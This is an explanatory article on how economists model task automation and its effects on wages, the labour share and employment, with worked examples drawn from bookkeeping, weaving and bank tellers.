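# Automation of Tasks and the Historical Movement of Workers Between Occupations

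## Tasks, jobs and occupations

Automation lets machines or software do work that people did before. People have feared that it will leave workers idle for about as long as factories have existed. English artisans known as the Luddites organised against textile machinery between 1811 and 1817. In February 1928 the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", when only 4.2% of American workers were unemployed, according to Nakamura and Zeira's *Automation and Unemployment* (2018). Economists use the term "technological unemployment" for a loss of work that is caused by machines and not offset by other work.

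Whether work disappears or only moves elsewhere depends on how cheap the machine is, how much more people buy when prices fall, what remains of the old job, and whether new kinds of work appear. To study these factors separately, economists now mostly break jobs into tasks.

### A bookkeeper's week

A task is a unit of work that produces output, such as recording a transaction, and that an employer can assign to a person or a machine. An occupation is a named kind of work made up of many tasks. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's public occupation database, O*NET OnLine, lists 28 tasks. It also lists a sample of the job titles these workers report, such as account clerk and accounts payable specialist.

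A job is narrower than an occupation. It is one person's position with one employer, and it includes whichever of the occupation's tasks that employer assigns. Two people in the same occupation can therefore have quite different jobs. An older description from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, also titled *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* (2004), covers both the "full-charge" bookkeeper who keeps a whole company's books and the clerk who handles a few specific accounts.

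Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm works 40 hours a week. The tasks below come from the O*NET list, slightly shortened, and the hours are invented for illustration.

| Task | Hours a week | Can an ordinary accounting program do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and record transactions | 10 | Yes |
| Calculate bills and payroll | 6 | Yes |
| Match order forms with invoices | 5 | Yes |
| Reconcile bank records | 4 | Yes |
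| Track down and report discrepancies | 5 | No |
| Answer questions about particular accounts | 5 | No |
| Complete tax and other government forms | 3 | No |
| Compile budget data with managers | 2 | No |

A program that follows fixed rules can do half of the bookkeeper's listed tasks, which take up 25 of the 40 hours. Somebody still has to do the other 15 hours of work. With the same software, the employer might dismiss the bookkeeper and share those hours among the other staff, or keep the bookkeeper and take on more clients.

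Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, describe how computers took over much of the recording, reconciling and tabulating that accounting clerks in the United States used to do, while people kept the problem-solving parts of the job. They estimate that the occupation, which still exists under its old name, shrank from 1.62 million workers in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while the real hourly pay of those in it rose.

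### Why economists turned to tasks

Economists long modelled technology as a multiplier on labour, so that a better tool made an hour of work count for more than an hour. To explain inequality, they let the multiplier grow faster for skilled workers than for unskilled ones. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out in *Tasks at work*, a review of the field, that in standard models of this kind, technology that favours skilled workers always raises the real wages of low-skill workers too, even as the gap between the two widens. Yet the real wages of less-educated Americans stagnated or fell over the past several decades. The older approach could attribute some of that to changes in labour supply and institutions, but it did not allow for this sort of technology to make anyone poorer.

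The other complaint was that the multiplier explained very little. Many studies had found that firms and industries with more computers employed more graduates, and economists called this skill-biased technical change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected that the term labels the correlation without explaining what computers do, or what people do with them, that makes graduates more valuable.

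A task-based approach distinguishes tools that help workers do a task from machines that take the task over. Treating technology only as a multiplier on workers' productivity misses this difference. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, while a welding robot does the welding instead of the worker. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that improvements like the better drill have fairly small effects on wages and inequality, whereas automation can lower the real wages of the people it displaces.

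In 1961 the economist David Champernowne published a model in which many tasks combine into one final output, and either labour or a machine can perform each task. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, used a model of this type to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. In it, firms buy labour-saving machines only where productivity is high, because where wages are low it is cheaper to hire people. The adoption of machines then widens the gap between countries further. Twenty years later, Zeira and his co-author Nakamura acknowledged two faults in the 1998 model. It allowed no growth beyond what extra machines and workers could account for, and it implied that workers' share of national income would eventually fall to zero, which has not happened.

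Zeira did not specify in his model which tasks machines would take over. Autor and colleagues proposed that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit steps and help people in tasks that call for problem-solving or complicated communication. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor then combined these ideas in a 2011 handbook chapter. In their model, workers have low, middle or high skill, tasks range from simple to complex, and more skilled workers have an advantage in more complex tasks. Some technologies make one group of workers more productive, while others let machines take over part of the task range, so the two kinds can affect the same worker's wage differently. Most later theory, including the models that add newly invented tasks, builds on this one.

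Two measures recur throughout this literature, labour demand and the labour share. Labour demand is how much work employers want at given wages, and economists often measure it by the total wage bill. The labour share is the part of the value produced that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. For example, a bookkeeping firm that produces $90,000 of value a year and pays $60,000 of it in wages has a labour share of two thirds. That is roughly the average Nakamura and Zeira cite for whole economies, though the figure has fallen in recent decades. Suppose the firm then buys software, cuts its prices and attracts so many clients that it produces $150,000 of value and pays $75,000 in wages. Its labour share falls to one half, but its labour demand rises by a quarter. In Acemoglu and colleagues' framework, automation always lowers the labour share, but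 its effect on labour demand depends on the case.

### How researchers observe tasks

No government records what people do hour by hour at work in enough detail to fill in the table above, so researchers rely mostly on three substitutes.

The oldest major source of data on job tasks is the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the US Department of Labor first published in 1939 to help public employment offices place job seekers. The department revised it four times, the last time in 1991. Its examiners watched people at work and rated more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 scales, including training time, physical demands and aptitudes. Autor and colleagues joined these ratings to census and survey records to follow American work from 1960 to 1998. They acknowledge that the examiners covered service occupations thinly, defined some scales loosely and left out important skills.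 The ratings also have no natural unit, since a score of four does not mean twice as much as a score of two. The researchers therefore converted each score into a rank within the 1960 distribution.

O*NET replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles and draws on surveys of workers. Its current version divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. It is hard to compare with the Dictionary because the two almost always describe the same task in different words. To match them, Autor and Thompson turned each description into a point in a mathematical space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. A 1977 task with no 2018 task near it counts as removed, and a 2018 task with no 1977 task near it counts as added. The number of tasks in each group depends on the cutoff the researchers choose for "near". The lists also include outdated office tasks. The bookkeeping entry, for example, still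 includes operating typewriters and comparing computer printouts with journals kept by hand.

The census is the third source. Respondents write down their job title and describe their work, and coders sort the answers into a few hundred occupations. This gives a long record of how many people worked in each occupation, but it doesn't list their tasks, and even the headcounts vary between sources. Autor and Thompson use census data to count 1.11 million bookkeeping clerks in 2018, while O*NET OnLine uses figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to report 1,613,400 for 2024. The gap more likely reflects differences in how the two sources count and classify people than a boom in bookkeeping, since the Bureau projects a decline in the occupation to 2034.

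The most serious gap in O*NET for anyone who wants to add tasks up into an occupation is that its surveys don't ask workers how long each task takes. They ask how often workers do a task and how important it is. Importance is a poor measure of time, since barbers give high importance ratings to both cutting hair and sterilising the scissors. Researchers have instead used importance, frequency, or O*NET's division of tasks into "core" and "supplemental" ones.

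*Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, August 2026) estimates how much time workers spend each day on nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations. It multiplies the number of times a worker does a task per day by how long the task takes each time. The frequencies come from O*NET. To estimate the durations, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.2, compare tasks two at a time and pick the longer one, which produced a ranking for each occupation. They then used a standard optimisation technique to find durations that fit the ranking and, when multiplied by frequency, add up to seven hours a day. They used the model only to rank tasks because the durations it gave when asked directly added up to more hours than people work.

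The researchers checked the rankings against those of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. Agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, ran from 0.50 for customer service representatives to 0.66 for human resources managers, about as high as the agreement between individual workers and their own group. This is decent support for the order of the tasks but weaker support for the hours, which nobody measured directly. In 64% of occupations the researchers also had to drop part of the ranking to make the calculation work, and a single average per occupation hides differences between jobs within it, such as full-charge bookkeeper and accounts payable clerk. Even so, the estimates cast doubt on the usual shortcut of inferring time from the core and supplemental labels, which explain only 1.3% of the variation in estimated time.

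### Counting occupations and counting tasks

The most famous forecast about automation shows how much the estimate depends on the unit counted. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two".

Frey and Osborne began with a workshop at Oxford University, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then picked nine O*NET measures of things they expected to be hard to automate, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labels and the nine measures, and used it to estimate the probability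 of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. Finally, they counted the workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the rest. It reproduced the labels well, scoring 0.894, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This means the labels fitted the nine measures consistently, but the test could not show that they were right. Frey and Osborne wrote that this can be judged only after an occupation has been computerised. They also did not try to forecast how the mix of occupations would change, and looked only at the substitution of machines for people in the jobs of 2010. Much of the coverage reported the 47% figure without mentioning these limits.

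Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that the forecast treated each occupation as a block. If bookkeeping is rated high-risk, every bookkeeper is counted, including those who spend most of the week on tasks no program can do. Arntz and colleagues accounted for differences in tasks between workers in the same occupation and found that, on average across 21 countries, 9% of jobs were automatable, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. The two studies cover different places, but differences between countries on that scale are far too small to explain the gap between 9% and 47%, most of which comes from assessing individual jobs instead of whole occupations.

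More than a decade later, both figures are out of date. Frey and Osborne expected office and administrative support jobs to be automated in the first wave, but the United States still had 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks in 2024. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, describe the long run of such predictions as "directionally right but temporally wrong", which seems fair for this one. Assumptions about which tasks are hard for machines became outdated even faster than the timetable. In 2013 creative work looked safe for decades, but poets, lyricists and creative writers are now among the 25 occupations that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find most exposed to language models, meaning that the models could save workers much of the time their tasks take. Arntz and colleagues' figure has the same weakness, because it also depended on what machines could do at the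 time.

Even when researchers measure exposure by task rather than by occupation, the results depend on whether they count tasks or weight them by working time. Massage therapists look highly exposed by task count, since 44% of their tasks involve things like treatment plans and records, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up 16% of their working time. For actuaries, the exposed share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time. Weighting by time replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, and most of those that leave the list are clerical or customer-service work. Bookkeeping clerks leave the list even though their score rises from 76% to 80%, because analytical occupations such as statisticians and credit analysts rise past them. These percentages are not forecasts of job losses, and the researchers warn that a highly exposed occupation need not see employment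 or wages fall.

Gupta and Kumar think the task-level reply may not hold for much longer. It assumes that machines take over tasks one at a time and that a person still coordinates the rest. AI agents, which take a goal and carry out all the steps towards it, could do the coordinating as well. Gupta and Kumar imagine a system that closes a company's monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, with one reviewer catching the errors of fifty such systems. An employer would then have little reason to keep fifty bookkeepers for the remaining fifth of the work. The argument is good, and it would make the whole occupation a sensible unit of analysis again for some kinds of office work. Their prediction that 93% of the 236 occupations they studied will reach at least moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030 is less trustworthy, because it comes from scores for AI ability and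 assumed speeds of adoption, much as the 47% came from a workshop's labels.

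## How a task moves from worker to machine, and what that does to wages

When an accounting program takes over invoice matching, the employer saves money and the clerk loses several hours of work a week. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use a model that weighs these two changes against each other to show why automation always lowers the labour share of the industry that adopts it, while its effect on labour demand varies.

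### A line of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo model an industry that makes one product by completing many tasks. They place the tasks along a line in order of how well people do them compared with machines. A task's position, z, ranges from N−1 at the left end, where machines compare best, to N at the right end, where people do, so the line always has a length of one. A threshold, I, lies between the ends. Machines can do every task to the left of I, and only people can do the tasks to the right of it. Automation moves I to the right.

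To the left of the threshold, the industry's output of task z is

y(z) = Aᴸγᴸ(z)l(z) + Aᴷγᴷ(z)k(z)

and to the right of it, where machines are no use, it is

y(z) = Aᴸγᴸ(z)l(z)

The superscripts L and K stand for labour and capital (machines and software) and are not exponents. The industry uses l(z) of its labour and k(z) of its machines for task z. The terms γᴸ(z) and γᴷ(z) measure how productive labour and machines are at that task. Aᴸ and Aᴷ measure how productive they are across all tasks, so a rise in Aᴸ makes workers better at every task they do.

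The plus sign in the first formula means that a machine can fully replace a worker at an automated task, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper. With a wage of W and a machine rental price of R, one unit of task z costs W/(Aᴸγᴸ(z)) if a worker does it and R/(Aᴷγᴷ(z)) if a machine does. The basic model assumes that machines are cheaper at every task they can do. Full replacement applies only to narrow tasks, such as welding car parts. In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) grants that the assumption of full replacement fits some work less well, such as dealing with customers who prefer a human.

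The tasks then combine into the industry's output, Y:

Y = [∫ y(z)^((σ−1)/σ) dz]^(σ/(σ−1)), where the integral runs from N−1 to N

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily the industry can make up for less of one task with more of another. When σ is close to zero, tasks are used in fixed proportions, as a car needs one chassis and four wheels. When σ equals one, the industry spends a constant share of its money on each task, whatever the task costs. When σ is above one, it spends a larger share on tasks that become cheaper.

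To find labour's part in all this, add up the weight of the tasks on each side of the threshold:

a = ∫ γᴷ(z)^(σ−1) dz, from N−1 to I (tasks that machines do)

b = ∫ γᴸ(z)^(σ−1) dz, from I to N (tasks that people do)

Γ(I,N) = b/(a+b)

Γ is the labour task content of production. It is easiest to read when σ equals one, because every weight is then 1 and Γ is just N−I, the fraction of tasks that people do. The labour share, sᴸ, follows from it:

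sᴸ = 1/(1 + ((1−Γ)/Γ)^(1/σ) × (AᴷK/AᴸL)^((σ−1)/σ))

K and L are the total stocks of machines and labour. The first factor after the "1 +" depends on how the industry divides tasks between people and machines. The second depends on how plentiful machines are compared with workers. It drops out when σ equals one, which leaves sᴸ = Γ.

### Displacement against productivity

The wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, or W = Y × sᴸ/L. If the number of workers is fixed, automation can change the wage only by changing output or the labour share.

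The change in the labour share is the displacement effect. For a small rise in I, its percentage size is

(1/σ) × (1−sᴸ)/(1−Γ) × the percentage change in Γ

Moving the threshold to the right shifts tasks from b to a, so Γ must fall and the displacement effect is always negative.

The change in output is the productivity effect. For each unit by which I rises, the logarithm of output goes up by

[(R/(Aᴷγᴷ(I)))^(1−σ) − (W/(Aᴸγᴸ(I)))^(1−σ)]/(σ−1)

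When σ equals one, this reduces to the logarithm of the ratio of the worker's cost to the machine's cost at the task. The effect is positive whenever the machine is cheaper, and it grows with the gap. For a given skill at the task, the effect is larger where wages are higher, because each hour of work the machine replaces costs more.

Automating a task lowers the labour share even when the machine is very cheap. A cheap machine reduces what an industry spends on the automated task, which leaves more of its costs in wages. Restrepo calls this the task-price effect. It raises the labour share when σ is below one, but never by enough to outweigh the displacement. Suppose ten tasks go together in fixed proportions, each costs $1, and people do six of them, so labour receives $6 of every $10. If a machine then takes over one of the six for free, labour receives $5 of every $9, or 56%, down from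 60%. Any positive price for the machine would push the share lower.

That result holds for the industry or firm that automates, if wages outside it don't change. For the whole economy, the labour share is harder to predict because spending also moves between industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo separate out this composition effect when they break down the growth of the total wage bill. In an economy that spends equally on two industries, with labour shares of 50% and 70%, moving five percentage points of spending from the first to the second raises labour's share of the total from 60% to 61%. If total output is unchanged, the wage bill rises by 1.7%. Their breakdown also includes the productivity effect, the change in each industry's task content, and a substitution effect, which covers changes in the relative price of workers and machines.

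Automation lowers the labour share in the industry that adopts it, but wages can rise or fall. They rise if output grows by a larger percentage than the labour share shrinks. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are good enough for firms to adopt but save them little money. These machines displace as many workers as excellent ones do, but the productivity gain that should offset the displacement is small. If an employer replaces a worker with a machine that is 5% cheaper, labour loses the whole task and the product becomes barely any cheaper.

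### An example with ten tasks

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with σ equal to one. People do six and machines do four. An invention then lets machines take over one of the six, while the numbers of workers and machines stay fixed and everyone still works.

The labour share falls from 6/10 to 5/10. To find the change in output, let r be the cost of producing a unit of a task with workers divided by the cost of producing it with machines, at the prices before the invention. The economy spends the same on every task and machines are r times cheaper, so each machine task has r times the output of each labour task.

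After the change, the same workers spread over five tasks instead of six, so each of those tasks gets 6/5 as much labour as before. The machines spread over five tasks instead of four, so each gets 4/5 as much machine time as the old machine tasks had. The task that changed hands gains an extra factor of r, because it moves from the output level of a labour task to that of a machine task. With σ equal to one, total output is the geometric average of the ten task outputs, so the new output divided by the old is

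[(6/5)⁵ × (4/5)⁵ × r]^(1/10) = 0.96^(1/2) × r^(1/10) = 0.98 × r^(1/10)

If the machine costs half as much as the worker, r is 2 and 2^(1/10) is 1.072, so output is 0.98 × 1.072 = 1.05 times its old level. The wage is output multiplied by the labour share, which falls to 5/6 of its old level, so the wage is 1.05 × (5/6) = 0.875 times what it was, a fall of 12.5%. If the machine costs a twentieth as much as the worker, 20^(1/10) is 1.349, output is 1.322 times its old level, and the wage is 1.322 × (5/6) = 1.102 times what it was, a rise of 10.2%.

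| Machine's cost as a fraction of the worker's | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +5% | 60% to 50% | −12.5% |
| 1/7.6 | +20% | 60% to 50% | 0 |
| 1/20 | +32% | 60% to 50% | +10% |

The middle row is the break-even point. Labour's share has shrunk by a sixth, so output has to grow by a fifth to keep the wage unchanged. Setting 0.98 × r^(1/10) equal to 1.2 gives r = 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. In this economy, a machine that does a task for a quarter of the worker's cost would still lower wages.

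Owners of machines gain in every row. Their share of output rises from 40% to 50%, so in the first row the rental price of a machine rises by 1.05 × (5/4), or 31%. Both this increase and the wage cut depend on the stock of machines being fixed. If firms could instead rent any number of machines at the old rental price, the wage would rise. With σ equal to one, the cost of a unit of output is a geometric average of the task costs, and competition keeps that cost equal to the price of output. Labour costs have a weight of 0.6 in the average before automation and 0.5 after it, so the wage has to rise by a factor of r^(1/5) to keep the average unchanged. For the machine that costs half as much as a worker, the wage rises by 15% instead of falling by 12.5%.

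Restrepo gives the general result, which he traces to work by Herbert Simon in 1965. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output, automation raises average wages as long as firms can get more machines without driving up their price. This seriously qualifies the pessimistic row of the table, because a fixed stock of machines describes the first years of a new technology better than the decades after it, when factories have had time to build more. Over the longer run, the model's case that automation harms workers depends on differences between workers.

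### Better tools and better machines

The example also quantifies the difference between automation and better tools. In each row below, technology halves the cost of one task in the ten-task economy, while the stocks of workers and machines again stay fixed.

| What improves | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine takes over a labour task at half the cost | +5% | 60% to 50% | −12.5% |
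| A tool doubles workers' speed at a task they keep | +7.2% | 60% | +7.2% |
| A machine gets twice as good at a task machines already do | +7.2% | 60% | +7.2% |

The last two rows come from doubling one of ten task outputs, which multiplies total output by 2^(1/10). No task moves from workers to machines, so the labour share stays the same and workers receive that share of the gain.

A factor-augmenting technology makes all labour or all machines more productive, raising Aᴸ or Aᴷ. When σ differs from one, a 1% rise in Aᴷ raises the wage by (1−sᴸ)/σ percent. This is always positive, so workers always gain when machines get better at tasks they already do. A 1% rise in Aᴸ changes the wage by 1 − (1−sᴸ)/σ percent, which is negative if σ is smaller than the machines' share of income, or below 0.4 when the labour share is 60%. Tasks must then be combined in such rigid proportions that most of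 the extra output from more productive workers exceeds what the machines can match, so the workers' labour loses value.

A tool that makes workers faster at a task can reduce demand for their labor. If a firm needs only a certain number of holes, a drill that works twice as fast halves the number of workers it needs to drill them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting" and assuming it raises their pay.

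Before the task model, economists usually modelled automation as a rise in Aᴷ. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, argue that this has unappealing implications. In the formulas above, for example, a rise in Aᴷ can never lower wages, and it lowers the labour share only if σ is above one. Restrepo points out that some studies of firms estimate that the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is below one, which in the older approach would mean that cheaper machines raise the labour share. In the task model, those studies are compatible with a falling labour share because they measure how firms respond when the price of machines or workers changes, whereas automation changes which tasks need workers.

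New tasks have the opposite effect to automation. When N rises, the line gains a task at its right end, which people do, and drops the task at its left end, which machines did. In the ten-task economy this would raise the labour share from 50% back to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting rise in labour demand the reinstatement effect. According to Restrepo, the labour share can stay roughly constant over the long run under steady automation if enough new tasks appear or if existing machines keep improving.

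### Ripple effects

So far all workers have been treated as identical, so displaced workers moved straight into the remaining tasks and all workers shared the effect. In Restrepo's fuller version, workers fall into groups by skill, education, age or region, and each group has its own tasks. When a machine takes over some of one group's tasks, members of that group offer to do other groups' tasks for less pay. For example, displaced bookkeepers apply for work as receptionists, which puts downward pressure on receptionists' pay, and some receptionists then look for shop work. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects.

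The propagation matrix is a table with a row and a column for every group of workers. The entry in row g and column j gives how much group g's wage falls when demand for group j falls, after every round of competition is over. Entries on the diagonal, where g and j are the same group, measure how much of its own loss a group bears. To find a group's wage change, economists first calculate the shock to each group, which is the productivity effect, plus any gain or loss from shifts in spending between products, minus the displacement. They then multiply each shock by the matching entry in the group's row and add up the results.

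Suppose clerks and carers are equal in number and earn the same. Machines take over a tenth of the clerks' tasks for about a fifth less than the clerks cost, σ is one, and firms can get more machines at a constant price. Workers as a whole have lost 5% of their tasks, and saving a fifth on 5% of the work raises average wages by about 1%. Since the labour share has fallen by 5%, output must have risen by about 6%. The shock is therefore 6% minus 10%, or −4%, for the clerks and +6% for the carers.

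| How much of its own shock each group keeps | Clerks' wage | Carers' wage |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −4% | +6% |
| 70%, with 30% passing to the other group | −1% | +3% |
| Half | +1% | +1% |

In the middle row, the clerks' wages change by 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6, or −1%. Average wages rise by 1% in every row, but the rows differ in how much of the clerks' loss the carers absorb. If clerks can become carers easily enough, both groups gain. The clerks could also gain without moving at all, but only if the machines cost little more than a third of what the clerks did. Restrepo concludes that a group's real wage falls only if its members can't easily move to other tasks and the machines save little money.

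Automation at one firm also affects other firms, so its effects are hard to judge by looking only at the firms that adopt it. Suppose a firm with a labour share of 60% automates a tenth of its workers' tasks at half the cost. Its costs fall by about 4%. If the price elasticity of demand for its product is 5, so that a 1% price cut brings in 5% more orders, the value of its sales rises by roughly 17%. Its employment rises by about 7%, even though it needs fewer people for each unit. With an elasticity of 3, employment falls by about 2%. In either case, some of the new customers came from rivals, who now need fewer workers. Restrepo warns that comparisons between firms miss both the productivity gain to the whole economy and displaced workers' ability to find other tasks, which determine wages.

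### When the assumptions fail

The basic model assumes that firms adopt a machine as soon as it exists. Where wages are too low for the machine to save money, as in Zeira's poorer countries, firms don't adopt it, and the threshold I has no effect on which tasks machines do. Price changes can also stop adoption partway. In the ten-task economy, automating the whole task makes workers cheaper and machines more expensive, which reduces the ratio of worker to machine costs to two thirds of its earlier level. If the machine's initial cost advantage were less than 1.5 to 1, firms would automate only part of the task. Adding an adoption cost, as Restrepo suggests, reduces both the displacement and the productivity gain.

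Most people would first question the assumption of full employment. The model has a fixed number of workers who all have jobs, so every loss of demand for labor lowers pay, and technological unemployment cannot occur. Restrepo relaxes this assumption by letting the amount of work fall when wages fall, either because people choose to work less or because they can't find a job. Suppose each 1% fall in the wage reduces hours by 0.5%. In the ten-task economy with the half-price machine, the wage then falls by 10% instead of 12.5%, hours fall by 5%, and output rises by only 2%. Total pay falls further than with full employment.

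Breaking the wage bill into its separate effects relies on a weaker assumption, that employers hire until another worker would add exactly as much value as the wage. An employer bound by a union agreement on staffing levels, for example, may not do so.

Perfect competition also rules out jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Economists call that excess a worker's rent, and it can arise from union bargaining or from firms paying well to keep their staff. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) show that when such jobs exist, automation targets them because the rent is part of the wage the employer can save.

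If a machine operator earns $40 an hour and could earn $25 in another job, while a machine would do the work for $35, the employer saves $5 an hour by switching. The economy loses $10 an hour, because it uses $35 worth of machinery to free a worker whose time is worth $25 elsewhere. The operator's pay falls by $15 an hour. If the operator had been earning $25, the employer would have kept the worker, which would have been the efficient choice.

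In the competitive model, the automation that firms adopt always makes the economy richer, even if the gains are divided unevenly. But when some workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere, automation can make the economy poorer because firms may adopt it to avoid paying those premiums. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the resulting losses offset 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation in the United States since 1980. Payroll data don't separate rents from the rest of wages, so this range depends on the model as well as the data. Even the lower end would mean that much of what firms saved by automating came from workers' premiums, with no matching gain in output. Automation also narrows pay differences within the group that loses tasks, since the members who earned a premium fall back towards the rest.

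## When only part of a job is automated

Machines seldom take over a whole occupation. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, traced what happened to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010. Most still existed in some form. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, such as boarding-house keepers, or because the technology they worked with became obsolete, such as telegraph operators. Bessen could attribute only the disappearance of elevator operators mainly to automation. There was a great deal of automation over those sixty years, but nearly all of it removed some of an occupation's tasks and left people with the rest.

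If software takes over 25 of a bookkeeper's 40 weekly hours of work, firms may employ more bookkeepers or fewer. That depends on how much more bookkeeping clients buy once it gets cheaper, and on whether the remaining 15 hours require more or less skill than the old job did. The change in skill also affects pay.

### When a lower price creates jobs

Bessen models a single industry, such as cotton weaving. Its output is q = A × L, where L is the amount of labour and A is how much each worker produces. If labour is the only cost and firms compete, the price equals the labour cost of one unit, p = w/A, where w is the wage. Customers buy a quantity D(p) at that price. Since the industry makes what customers buy, D(p) = A × L, and so

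L = D(p)/A

A better machine raises A. Each unit then needs less labour, which lowers L, but the price also falls, which raises D(p). The net effect is

d ln L / d ln A = ε − 1

where ε is the price elasticity of demand. If output per worker rises by 1%, the price falls by 1%, customers buy ε% more, and each unit needs 1% less labour. Employment therefore grows only if ε is greater than 1.

Suppose a machine halves the labour needed for each unit, and the price halves as a result. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, sales rise by a factor of 2^ε, and employment is multiplied by half that factor, or 2^(ε−1).

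| Price elasticity of demand | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as high | Doubles |
| 1 | Twice as high | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | Falls by 29% |
| 0 | No change | Falls by 50% |

An elasticity just above 1 is enough for employment to grow only if labour is the whole cost. If wages make up 60% of the cost and the rest stays the same, halving the labour lowers the price by only 30%. With an elasticity of 2, sales roughly double and employment rises by about 2%. For small improvements, the elasticity has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of the cost, or about 1.7 when that share is 60%. The threshold is higher still if the machine is expensive, or if a firm with few competitors keeps the savings as profit.

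A single firm can meet this requirement by taking customers from its rivals, but a whole industry has to find new customers or persuade existing ones to buy more.

### Why jobs grow and then shrink

In 1844 the French engineer Jules Dupuit observed that the value people place on a good depends on how they use it. If stone gets cheaper, builders who already use it save money, and others start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. Bessen applies this idea to cloth. Almost anyone would pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but people buy curtains only when cloth is cheap.

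To see what this does to employment, suppose there are possible uses for 100 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly from $0 to $10 a yard. People buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Weavers earn $10 an hour, and their labour is the only cost.

| Price per yard | Yards bought | Elasticity | Hours of weaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| $8 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| $5 | 50 | 1 | 25 |
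| $2 | 80 | 0.25 | 16 |
| $1 | 90 | 0.11 | 9 |

When cloth is expensive, most uses are still out of reach, so a price cut brings in many new buyers relative to the existing ones. By the time it costs $2, people already have cloth for most of the uses they want. The technology is the same throughout the table. Weavers keep getting more productive, which creates jobs until the price reaches $5 and destroys them afterwards. Bessen proves that the elasticity also passes from above 1 to below 1 as the price falls if values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution. Rising incomes also bring more uses within reach.

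He fitted a lognormal version to long runs of US data on cotton cloth, steel and cars, and calculated the elasticity at the start and end of the period.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Employment in all three industries rose for decades while productivity grew quickly, but later fell. Output per worker in cotton textiles increased nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth increased a hundredfold. Bessen (2015) estimates in *Toil and Technology* that power looms removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth over the century, so weaving jobs could grow only if output rose more than fiftyfold. The number of factory weavers did grow, though that count leaves out hand weavers, whose trade collapsed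 in Britain. Factory jobs declined much later. American mills making broad-woven fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and employment in the steel industry fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

These estimates are a good guide to the direction of change but not to exact values. Bessen himself calls the elasticities very rough. His demand curves explain at least 98% of the variation in consumption per person, but many curves would fit such data, because productivity and consumption both moved mostly one way for long periods. His predictions of employment also use the actual figures for population, imports and working hours, so falling prices don't have to account for the whole rise in jobs. Employment dropped below the predictions after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles, which he attributes to foreign competition.

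Even so, the two main alternative explanations don't explain the growth phase well. One is that manufacturing sheds workers because its productivity grows faster than other sectors'. But productivity in cotton textiles grew by 3% a year from 1820 to 1900, faster than the 2.3% to 2.6% in American grain farming, yet textile employment rose sharply while farming's share of workers fell. The other is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. This fits the late twentieth century but doesn't explain why nineteenth-century Americans, who were also getting richer, bought so much more cloth.

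Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, also tested the idea on computers. If demand for manufactured goods had become less elastic than demand for other things, computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. From 1984 to 2007, greater computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing industries and a weak increase in employment in the others. This is only a correlation, and Bessen inferred the difference in elasticities instead of measuring it, but his model predicted the right direction of change outside the three industries he had built it on.

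### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are the best-known modern example. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and sped up in the mid-1990s, and by 2015 the country had more than 400,000. The machines took over two of the most common teller tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. According to Bessen, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by 43%, and teller employment did not fall.

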